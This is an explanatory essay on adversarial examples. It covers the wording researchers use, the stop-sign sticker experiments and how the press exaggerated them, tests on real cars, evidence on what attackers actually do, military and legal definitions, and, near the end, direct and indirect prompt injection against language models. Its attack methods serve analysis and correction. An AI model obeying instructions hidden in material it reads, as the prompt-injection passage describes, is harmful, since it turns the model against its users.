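The comparison with Clever Hans reached adversarial examples through music research. In *On horses in MIR*, Sturm (2014) used "horse" for a system that seems capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising a genre of music, but relies on irrelevant characteristics of the recording. Papernot and colleagues' software library for making adversarial examples is called CleverHans, and its documentation credits one of Sturm's talks for the name. Goodfellow later explained the connection by saying that algorithms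 often get the right answer for the wrong reason.

Other researchers use the name "Clever Hans" where there is no attacker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) applies it to any model that relies on shortcuts in its training data instead of the relevant features.

The Clever Hans comparison suits non-robust features fairly well. The questioners' body language predicted the right answer, just as a faint texture may predict "cat". But the horse could not do arithmetic, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that networks also learn from features people can see. A faint texture may also be a real property of a cat's fur, while a questioner's posture has nothing to do with the sum.

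The comparison fails for perturbations that contain no useful cue. Nakkiran's network for telling black images from white ones had no hidden cue to use, and it became fragile by fitting wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a network can be sensitive to a change without relying on anything in it to classify normal images. *Spartan Networks* (2018) is therefore wrong to conclude that networks must focus on features that are not essential to the true class just because they classify normal images well and adversarial ones badly.

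A successful attack is therefore not enough to identify a Clever Hans. The investigators hid the questioners' faces and checked whether the horse could still answer. Researchers can similarly remove a suspected cue and check whether accuracy on normal images falls. Even if accuracy falls, the system may still be useful. Sturm's research led to the conclusion that a "horse" might be entirely good enough for its intended job, according to Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*.

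### Fooled and brittle

Fooling a person means giving them a false belief. In the KDnuggets article, Goodfellow writes that the changes make a classifier "believe" that an image belongs to the wrong class. But a standard classifier only scores the classes on its list, so it cannot indicate that the picture shows a panda and that someone has tampered with it.

"Fooled" also implies that the attack worked. Goodfellow's preferred definition requires only that the attacker intended to cause a mistake. If success were required, he points out, every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition. "Mislead" has similar drawbacks but is a convenient short verb if it means only that the model gave a wrong answer.

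"Brittle" is clearer when it describes a feature, as in Ilyas and colleagues' paper, than when it describes a whole network. A brittle object, such as a pane of glass, breaks under many kinds of stress, but ordinary networks often tolerate random changes much larger than the perturbations that cause them to misclassify. They are fragile to changes in particular directions, which ordinary accuracy tests rarely sample.

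The word "robust" can mislead in the same way. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood perturbations that limited the largest change to any pixel (the L-infinity norm), but Goodfellow notes that other researchers broke it with perturbations that limited the sum of the pixel changes instead. He adds that the proof for each certified defence available in 2018 also covered only one way of measuring the perturbation.

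### Plainer wording

"Perturbation" is the safest of the common terms because it implies nothing about the size, appearance or cause of the change. "Non-robust feature" is also safe if the writer gives the budget and the norm, and has evidence that the pattern predicts the label. The other words usually have a plain replacement:

| Common wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|
| The network has a blind spot. | The network misclassifies an image very close to this one. |
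| We added adversarial noise. | We added a perturbation calculated from the network's gradient. |
| The change is imperceptible. | No pixel value changed by more than 2/255, and viewers did no better than chance at spotting the altered image. |
| This adversarial example is a bug. | It misleads this network but not separately trained copies. |
| This adversarial example is a feature. | The perturbation contains a pattern that also helps to classify normal images. |
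| The pattern is an artefact. | The pattern appears only in networks with this design or training method. |
| The network is a Clever Hans. | The network's accuracy on normal images falls when we remove this cue. |
| The network was fooled. | The network labelled the panda "gibbon". |
| The network is brittle. | Its accuracy fell from 95% to 0% under L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. |

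## The altered stop sign: what was tested and what was reported

The best-known adversarial example outside the research field is a stop sign with a few stickers on it. In the actual experiment, a small classifier that the researchers had trained themselves misread the sign, and no car was using that classifier. In the popular version of the story, a self-driving car reads the sign as a speed limit.

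### The experiment

A perturbation on a real sign has to work under conditions that don't affect an image file. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera's sensor may not detect a very faint change. The attacker can alter the sign but not the street behind it. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues reported that printed adversarial signs stopped working when the distance and angle changed.

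Later that month, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, presented a method designed for these conditions. They knew of no publicly available classifier for American road signs, so they trained one on 4,597 images of 17 common signs, each resized to 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 91% of its test images correctly.

They then searched for a perturbation δ that minimised

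$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(x_i+M\delta,\;y^*) .$$

M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss for the chosen wrong answer, y*, over k photographs of the sign taken from different positions, so a single set of stickers has to work in all of them. The search requires the classifier's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

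The researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to one side. They cropped each photograph to the sign and gave it to the classifier, aiming for the answer "speed limit 45".

A later version of the paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), added a second classifier and a drive-by test. The classifier was trained on German road signs, with the German stop signs replaced by American ones. In the drive-by test, a smartphone mounted on a car filmed the sign as the car drove toward and past it at up to 20 mph, starting about 250 feet away. The researchers cropped the sign from every tenth frame and classified it.

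The table shows how often each classifier gave the chosen wrong answer. A dash marks a test with no reported figure.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Still photographs | Video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faintly altered poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | American signs | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white rectangular stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
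| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The American classifier correctly labelled every photograph of the unaltered sign, with an average confidence of 96.8%. Its confidence in its wrong answers was much lower. With the rectangular stickers, its average confidence in "speed limit 45" was 62.4%, and in one photograph taken from five feet away it assigned 37% to that label and 31% to "stop".

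The car in the drive-by test only carried the phone, and its own systems were not tested. Cropping also made the classifier's task easier than a car's, because a car must first find the sign in a view of the whole street, usually with a separate program called an object detector. Eykholt and colleagues did not test detectors in this study, but in separate work they extended the method to one called YOLO.

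### Why random tape would not be expected to work

The researchers shaped the stickers to look like ordinary vandalism and calculated their colours. To choose the positions, they first let the perturbation cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. They put the stickers in those places, where the classifier was most vulnerable.

Small errors in making the stickers seem to affect the results. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers failed to produce the target answer in 5 of 15 photographs. All 5 were taken from 10 feet away or less. The researchers suspected that some stickers did not match the calculated regions. They also had to widen the rectangular stickers by hand because resizing made them too narrow in photographs taken from the side.

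Someone putting up tape at random has no gradient to follow and could find a suitable pattern only by luck. Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise suggests that this would rarely work, although enough tape could hide a sign from anyone. The stop-sign experiments compared altered signs with clean ones, not with signs that had the same stickers in random places, so they don't show how often ordinary tape would cause a mistake.

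### What the press reported

Some accounts made clear what the researchers had tested. The Tech Policy Lab, a University of Washington group involved in the work, explained in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017) that the photographs went into "the researchers' road sign classifier in lab testing". Morris (2017), in the Fortune article *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, reported that the demonstration did not use any commercial system. He also quoted the researchers' warning, in their FAQ, that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

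IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) noted that the researchers had trained their classifier on only about 4,500 signs and that real cars probably use better classifiers. But it described white-box access as showing signs to the system and observing its answers, which is black-box access. This mistake made the experiment's attack sound easier than it was.

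Autoblog (2017) reported that researchers had worked out "how to hack self-driving cars". Later in the article, it explained that an attacker would have to know or approximate the car's algorithm. It also cited an engineer at Voyage, a self-driving company, who said that a car could check whether a sign made sense for its location and could compare data from several sensors.

Other accounts described the researchers as fooling a car rather than a classifier. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* said that they "tricked self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases. Digital Trends mentioned laboratory conditions but wrote that the team had confused a self-driving car. A UC San Diego news page described the work as a demonstration on self-driving cars. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that the stickers could "cause a car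 to think" a stop sign was a speed limit (*Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs*, 2017). Car Throttle's *Self-Driving Cars Could Be Fooled Into Dangerous Manoeuvres* went furthest, reporting that the researchers had hacked an unnamed manufacturer's driving software and run their tests on it.

The story of the car and the sticker predates the experiment. In April 2017, three months before the paper, the BBC published an article by Aviva Rutkin with a scene in which a self-driving car comes to a stop sign in an imagined 2022. Low (2017) reposted the article's opening in *The Tiny Changes That Can Cause AI To Fail*. In *Tiny Changes Can Cause An AI To Fail*, on the forum Slashdot, Luthair summarised the article as a warning that a small sticker could make a sign invisible to such a car. Writers who already knew this scene may have found it easy to assume that the later results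 involved a car.

### From a speed limit to a green light

The story reached policymakers in August 2019 through *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Marcus Comiter for Harvard's Belfer Center. Its introduction describes a terrorist who needs only electrical tape and "a good pair of walking shoes". With $1.50 worth of tape, he can "transform a stop sign into a green light" for a self-driving car. In this scenario, doing so at the largest intersections of major cities would bring the transport system to a halt.

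Six of the report's footnotes on the altered stop sign cite the published version of Eykholt and colleagues' paper, which doesn't support the claim that a classifier read the sign as a green light. The American classifier could not have given that answer, because none of its 17 classes was a green light. The closest was "signal ahead", a warning sign. The German collection also consists of road signs. The report describes the attack as a two-inch piece of white tape on the sign's upper corner, but the experiment with rectangles used two black and two white ones.

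A car that relied on the sign alone might fail to stop whether it read the sign as "speed limit 45" or "green light", so the danger could be real even though the label is wrong. But the report presents a prediction about a self-driving car as an established fact. The prediction about large intersections is also odd, because they usually have traffic lights instead of stop signs.

The report's list of what a terrorist would need to buy also conflicts with its own technical chapter, which says that an attacker needs access to the model, its training data or its outputs, and otherwise has to rely on trial and error. Besides buying the tape, which may cost $1.50, someone has to calculate where to put it.

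The Belfer Center report also contrasts these attacks with ordinary software bugs and attributes them to limitations that "currently cannot be fixed". The report is right that the attacks don't depend on a programming mistake that someone could correct in the code. But Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples exploit accidents of a particular training run, and better training might remove those. "Cannot be fixed" was reasonable in 2019 if it meant that no complete fix existed, but not if it meant that nothing helped, since adversarial training already gave partial protection.

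The report goes further when it calls the weakness "just a fact of mathematical life", at least for the foreseeable future. The inevitability theorems assume that the images of each class are spread out, which probably isn't true of photographs, so they probably don't support this claim. The report's own argument is that training data are finite while an attacker's possible changes are infinite. That doesn't prove that the weakness is unavoidable, because in one of Schmidt and colleagues' models, a single example was enough to learn a classifier that withstood every small change.

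A car may not be vulnerable even if its network is, because engineers can combine the network's output with a map, other sensors or what the car detected a moment earlier. The report acknowledges in a footnote that commercial systems may have many such safeguards but may still be open to attack. Its main recommendation, that organisations using AI for high-risk tasks should plan for attacks, doesn't depend on the green light example.

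### First tests on real cars

Researchers at Harman, a company that makes car electronics, carried out the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). They had no access to the car's software, so they altered signs to mislead their own classifier and relied on transfer, meaning that the same signs would also mislead the car's system. They used speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised only those.

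The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work on the car and did not want to print hundreds of them, so they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television. They photographed the screen from different angles and distances and ran the photographs through a different classifier, which misclassified about 100 candidates in more than 90% of the usable photographs. They chose the final signs from these by hand, printed them at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert.

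The car passed the signs at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs misled it, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. So attacks can transfer to a real car, but the 40% applies to a carefully selected group of signs. It also counts signs that made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported a much simpler alteration. They used a short strip of black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. The camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign in limited tests. The camera's manufacturer, Mobileye, objected that a person might also misread it. If so, the sign is a doubtful adversarial example, because the tape partly changed the speed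 it appeared to show.

### Four car models and thirty combinations

The broadest of these tests on real cars appears in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. To keep the results anonymous, they listed five candidates (a Tesla, a Toyota, a Nissan, a Mazda and a Hyundai) without revealing which four they had used.

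They tried to hide signs from the cars with three published methods, including Eykholt and colleagues'. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt each method with advice from its inventors. They designed the stickers to work against two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. That gave five pairs of car and sign, so three methods and two detectors made 30 combinations.

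| Sign and car | Combinations tested | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, car 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Stop sign, car 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 25 mph sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 | 18 | 0 |

The researchers tried each combination three times. Two of the 30 combinations worked every time and the rest never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks on models other than the one used to make the stickers. One of the three methods had worked on a commercial car in its original paper but failed in all ten of its combinations here.

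These percentages measure different things. The 51.6% comes from separate video frames or photographs given to research models. In the car tests, an attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The 6.67% isn't comparable with the 40% from Morgulis and colleagues either. They counted a car that ignored a sign as a failed attack, while Wang and colleagues counted it as a success.

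The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four.

### How a car's memory protects it

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it, and drove past the place where it had been 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the detection every time, while car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than about three seconds.

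With such a memory, a car needs to recognise a sign only once on its approach. An attacker who wants to hide the sign must therefore succeed all the way, while one who wants the car to detect a fake sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the approach contains m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack has a success rate of x in each. Wang and colleagues' formulas then reduce to

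$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake sign appears})=1-(1-x)^m .$$

For x = 50% and m = 5, the chance of hiding a real sign is about 3%, and the chance of making a fake one appear is about 97%. An attack with an average success rate of 50% can therefore fail or work almost every time, depending on which of these it is meant to do.

Wang and colleagues applied the full formula, which lets the success rate vary with distance, to research models. For hiding attacks that had to transfer to another model, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. The success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker had full access to the model. The method hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would get another chance to recognise it.

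The formula probably overstates the protection because it treats the stretches as independent. Stickers that work at 20 metres are likely to work at 18 metres too, so an attack that works early is more likely to keep working than the formula predicts.

Memory also can't explain the whole gap. Car 1 had no memory, yet none of the six combinations hid the stop sign from it. Car 2 had a memory and was the only car the attacks misled. Many of the stickers may not have transferred to the cars' detectors.

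### Why two combinations worked, and what the study did not test

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from car 2. One used Eykholt and colleagues' method with Faster R-CNN, and the other used a different method with YOLOv5. Because car 2 remembers signs, the stickers must have kept it from recognising the sign at any point during the approach. The car's software is secret, so nobody outside the company can say exactly why. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned its system differently for different signs, since the same car recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

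The other four sets of stickers had no effect on car 2's reading of the stop sign, so its detector did not misread the sign just because it had stickers on it. This is further evidence that the exact pattern matters. However, the 100% success rate is uncertain because it comes from only three tries. An attack that works half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight.

The cars drove at 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park where the tests took place. This may have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, but just over 2 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign and the stickers have a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives the attack a 24% chance of success at 5 mph and a 79% chance at 30 mph.

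All the car tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they don't show what would happen at night or in rain. They covered attacks that hide real signs but not attacks that use fake ones, which the formula suggests are easier against a car with a memory. The researchers had no access to the cars' models, and an attacker who did might do better. They recorded which signs each car displayed to its driver, not whether the car braked or drove through a junction.

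The university's March 2025 press release (UC Irvine, 2025) begins by announcing that stickers on "stop or speed limit signs" can "confuse self-driving vehicles". The tests support this for the stop sign with one car model, but none of the 18 combinations tried on speed-limit signs hid the sign from a car.

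## Attack and threat: the language of security, standards and law

Researchers altered the stop signs, although stories about the signs often involve someone malicious. In computer security, "attack" implies a person with a goal, some access to a system, and limits on what they can change. A vulnerability is a weakness that such a person could exploit.

Researchers who study adversarial examples use the words "attack" and "adversary" even when there is no attacker. When a paper reports that PGD "attacked" a network, it means that a researcher ran an optimisation routine on a model, often their own. The "adversary" in a formula usually means only that the calculation assumes the worst perturbation allowed. The calculation can show that an error exists, but not that anyone would look for it or gain from it.

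### What attackers are free to do

Gilmer and colleagues compared the usual research problem with the situations of real attackers. In the research problem, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small budget. Well over fifty papers on defences followed these rules, and many gave security as their reason. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit:

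| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam that must advertise a product, or malware that must still run |
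| Anything at all | A fake face shown to a stolen phone |

An attacker may prefer a subtle change because it could go undetected for longer. But if that fails, the attacker can usually try an obvious change or start from a different image.

Gilmer and colleagues found an easier method than adversarial examples for several threats that other papers had used as motivation. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. Someone who alters a cheque so that only a machine misreads the amount could be caught if a bank teller compares the picture with the payment, so ordinary forgery may work better.

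They also described an attack in which someone submits unperturbed images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on these images. With the CIFAR-10 accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues reported, an attacker would need about 21 images on average to find an error in the normally trained network and about 11 in the adversarially trained one.

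A defence against small changes may fail against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network with changes that left the digit readable but were not limited to the budget. When they altered only the background, the network's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew random lines across digits, they needed a median of six tries to find an error, without access to the network's parameters.

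Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about part of the paper's argument. They suggested that a model that makes errors in more of the input space should be easier to attack. He replied that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The gradient sign formula, for example, leads directly to an error near most images, even though the points it produces take up no volume. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might later help security.

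### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

A security company also gave the researchers data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in its training data. In a small selection of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

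This sample could easily have missed gradient-based attacks because it contained pages on which the detector was uncertain. Adversarial examples often produce confident mistakes, and a page that the detector confidently labelled harmless would not have been in the sample.

Their other case studies show why an attacker might not use gradients. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, some without machine learning, and a spammer had to get past all of them without immediate feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time these teams spent.

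The paper's title is firmer than its conclusion. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". Attackers have little reason to publish their methods, and an altered file doesn't necessarily show how someone chose the alterations. Later papers have repeated the title's claim without always adding evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it.

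Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs to it, as a white-box attack requires. Another 34.6% said outsiders could submit inputs but not obtain the model.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that outsiders could make with the number that published black-box attacks needed. Eight of eleven attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants reported a limit in that range. Most systems allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The attacks could still work on more systems than those with a limit in that range, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system with a higher limit or none. About 29% of participants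 reported such systems.

Grosse and colleagues overstated their result when they called the 4.1% of models "vulnerable", because the survey measured access and nobody tested whether an attack on those models would succeed. The figure also leaves out employees, thieves, and attackers who rely on transfer from another model.

Companies have been slow to respond to the threat. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite a survey of 28 companies in which only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They also examined eight supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning. Several were academic experiments, and others were weaknesses that researchers had reported to the company concerned.

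The clearest crime among the eight was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face recognition check and obtained $77 million. The case counts as an adversarial example if the term covers any input designed to cause a mistake, but not if the input must be a slightly changed version of one that the system had classified correctly.

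### The case for worst-case tests

Some deployed systems face opponents every day. Spammers, malware authors and people who stream pirated video have a reason to get past filters, and they adapt when a filter improves. Their methods may be crude, but a designer still has to consider inputs that someone chose because the filter misclassifies them.

Researchers have also shown that more technical attacks can work on commercial products. In one case that Raff and colleagues discuss, researchers got malicious files past an antivirus program's machine-learning detector. Raff and colleagues considered a more robust model one of the few workable remedies, because the company sold the program to home users and anyone could study a copy.

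In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used gradients to create files that misled one component of Gmail's malware detection. This was a realistic white-box attack because Google had published the component's parameters. The researchers had Google's permission and sent the files only to themselves. Some files got past the whole system, and Google then deployed a more robust version of the component. Nasr and colleagues still wrote that there were very few known cases of criminals using gradients to harm a real system.

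Perturbations are usually limited so that the correct label stays the same. This reason doesn't apply to malware, because a malicious file stays malicious as long as it still does its damage. Nasr and colleagues counted the altered bytes to compare defences, although an attacker wouldn't have to keep the number small.

Worst-case tests are useful even when no attacker exists, because they reveal faults that ordinary test images rarely would. Raff and colleagues, despite their paper's title, call research on such faults fundamentally important for understanding what models learn. They also expect adversarial attacks to become more attractive as companies block easier ways to attack their systems.

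Whether a company should use a robust model depends partly on how often it expects attacks. Raff and colleagues offer a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. Assume that all errors cost the same, that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs. The robust model then makes fewer errors only if

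$$z<pA .$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one is worth using only if it is more than 94.05% accurate. Ilyas and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was about 4.5 points less accurate than their ordinary network, which scored 95.3%, so it would be worth using only if almost 5% of inputs were attacks. The threshold rises to about 6% once we account for the robust network's accuracy under attack, which was only 70.9% at the maximum perturbation size it was trained for.

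If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake, the threshold under Raff and colleagues' assumptions falls from almost 5% to about 0.05%, or one input in 2,000. They consider robustness most important for governments, banks, and companies whose models many other businesses use.

### Military systems

RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, considered how practical these attacks would be in war. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from the Defense Department's AI systems. They asked what an enemy would need to know to design such an attack and whether the enemy could deliver it.

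Zhang and colleagues found many of the attacks infeasible in practice, because an enemy would need too much knowledge of the system and would often have no practical way to alter its inputs. Established methods that don't target the AI could be cheaper and more effective. They concluded that these attacks posed less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implied. Combining data from different kinds of sensor could reduce the risk further.

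This conclusion doesn't cover attacks that make a system detect something that isn't there. Wang and colleagues' analysis of cars that remember road signs suggests that such attacks can be easier in some systems. "Less risk than academic research implies" doesn't mean low risk, and RAND still recommended developing robust models and watching for new attacks.

In March 2025, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, announced SABER, a 24-month programme to test such attacks in the field. The announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), noted that most demonstrations had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. According to the *SABER* programme page, nobody had demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown".

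SABER pays specialists to act as the enemy, a practice known as red teaming. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises with driverless ground vehicles, followed by similar exercises with drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and neglected sensors, data links and other parts of the system. DARPA told applicants that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors, which should help test RAND's advice about combining them.

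The software company Kitware (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had won a two-year contract to develop physical attacks for SABER and take part in field tests.

An enemy may also prefer to break into the computers around a model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker can get access.

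### Official definitions

In March 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to the field's terms. It classes adversarial examples as "evasion", one of several kinds of attack on AI systems that make predictions. The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to protect them against adversarial examples where appropriate (Article 15). Recital 76 explains the purpose of these rules but doesn't create a separate duty.

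| Document | Operative words | What they include | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide | Attacks that "exploit the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems" | Evasion, poisoning, and attacks that extract private data | Inaccuracy and other failures without an adversary |
| AI Act, Article 15 | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Deliberate inputs of any kind, with large or small changes | Any test of whether the correct label stayed the same |
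| AI Act, Recital 76 | "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities" | Attacks on training data, trained models and the computers that run them | Accidental errors and tests by people without malice |

Article 15's wording is close to the definition that OpenAI and Gilmer and colleagues used, which is based on the attacker's intent. It would cover a faint perturbation, and also a sign that someone knocked over to mislead a car. This suits a law about protecting products, because attackers don't have to stay within the perturbation limits that researchers set. But a company can't show that it meets such a broad requirement by reporting only its robust accuracy at a limit of 8/255.

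The article and the recital also describe the attacker differently, as an "unauthorised" third party in Article 15 and a "malicious" one in the recital. Someone who tests a product without permission to report its faults is unauthorised but not malicious. Article 15 places adversarial examples under cybersecurity and deals separately with errors and faults that arise without an attack.

The introduction to NIST's guide is less careful than its classification. It lists "well-known cases" in which perturbations caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, stop signs to be misread, and people wearing glasses to be misidentified "in high-security settings". The best-known results with stop signs and glasses came from researchers' experiments, but a reader could easily mistake the list for a record of crimes or accidents. Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both this guide and *Real Attackers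 Don't Compute Gradients*, which found no such incidents in a public database.

### Prompts to language models

Many people now also use "adversarial" for text that makes a language model misbehave. NIST's classification partly separates this from evasion, which it lists only under predictive AI. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it uses the term "prompt injection". In a direct attack, the user writes the harmful prompt. In an indirect attack, somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the user may be the victim.

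Both kinds of attack use an input that someone designed to cause a failure, so the broad definition fits. The narrower meaning of "adversarial example" doesn't carry over so well:

- **There may be no original input.** A person can write a prompt from scratch, so there is nothing to compare it with and no perturbation to measure.
- **The correct answer may depend on a rule.** A panda is still a panda after a small perturbation, but whether a chatbot should answer a request depends on its developer's policy. Two companies could disagree about whether the same reply is a failure.
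- **The cause may be different.** Some harmful prompts come from gradient searches and look like gibberish, much like the perturbations added to images. Others are readable requests or instructions. A model that follows a hidden instruction may have understood the text correctly but failed to recognise that it shouldn't obey it.

Evidence about image classifiers doesn't necessarily explain why language models fail. It also isn't clear that the AI Act's phrase "unauthorised third party" covers a paying customer who gets a chatbot to break its rules, since the customer has permission to use the chatbot.

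The meaning of "vulnerability" has changed too. In ordinary software, it often refers to a particular flaw that an update can repair. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report by Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), identifies 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI and finds that updates can only partly fix many of them. It recommends treating some as "structural risks rather than patchable bugs" and managing them with monitoring and limits on what a system can do. This position is more careful than the Belfer Center report's claim that the weaknesses currently can't be fixed.

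### Do metaphors change policy preferences?

People who object to words such as "attack" often assume that such words affect what readers want governments to do. The best-known evidence comes from experiments about crime. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as showing that people who thought of crime as a "virus" infecting a city were more likely to support rehabilitation than those who thought of it as a "beast" preying on the city. This result may not be dependable, since Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated the test in 2014 and found no effect of the metaphor on people's preferences.

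Cheng and colleagues studied the metaphors that people themselves choose for AI. They collected almost 12,000 from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, including "tool", "brain" and "thief". The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, explained about 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness to use AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, but the study can't show that the word caused the distrust, since people who already distrust AI may be more likely to choose that word.

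*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that AI researchers and companies benefit from words with both a technical and an everyday meaning, such as "hallucination" and "alignment". The everyday meaning attracts attention, and the speaker can fall back on the technical one when challenged. "Attack" fits this pattern when a paper uses it for an optimisation routine but mentions criminals in its introduction. LaCroix and colleagues believe such words influence policy, but they support this with philosophical analysis and examples, not an experiment.

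None of these studies tested the metaphors used for adversarial examples. Researchers could give people the same account of the stop-sign experiment, but vary whether it calls the result an "attack", a "blind spot", an "optical illusion" or a "classification error". They could then ask whether people would ban the system, require more testing or punish those who alter signs. Also telling some participants that no self-driving car had to read the sign would show whether the choice of word matters as much as omitting that fact.
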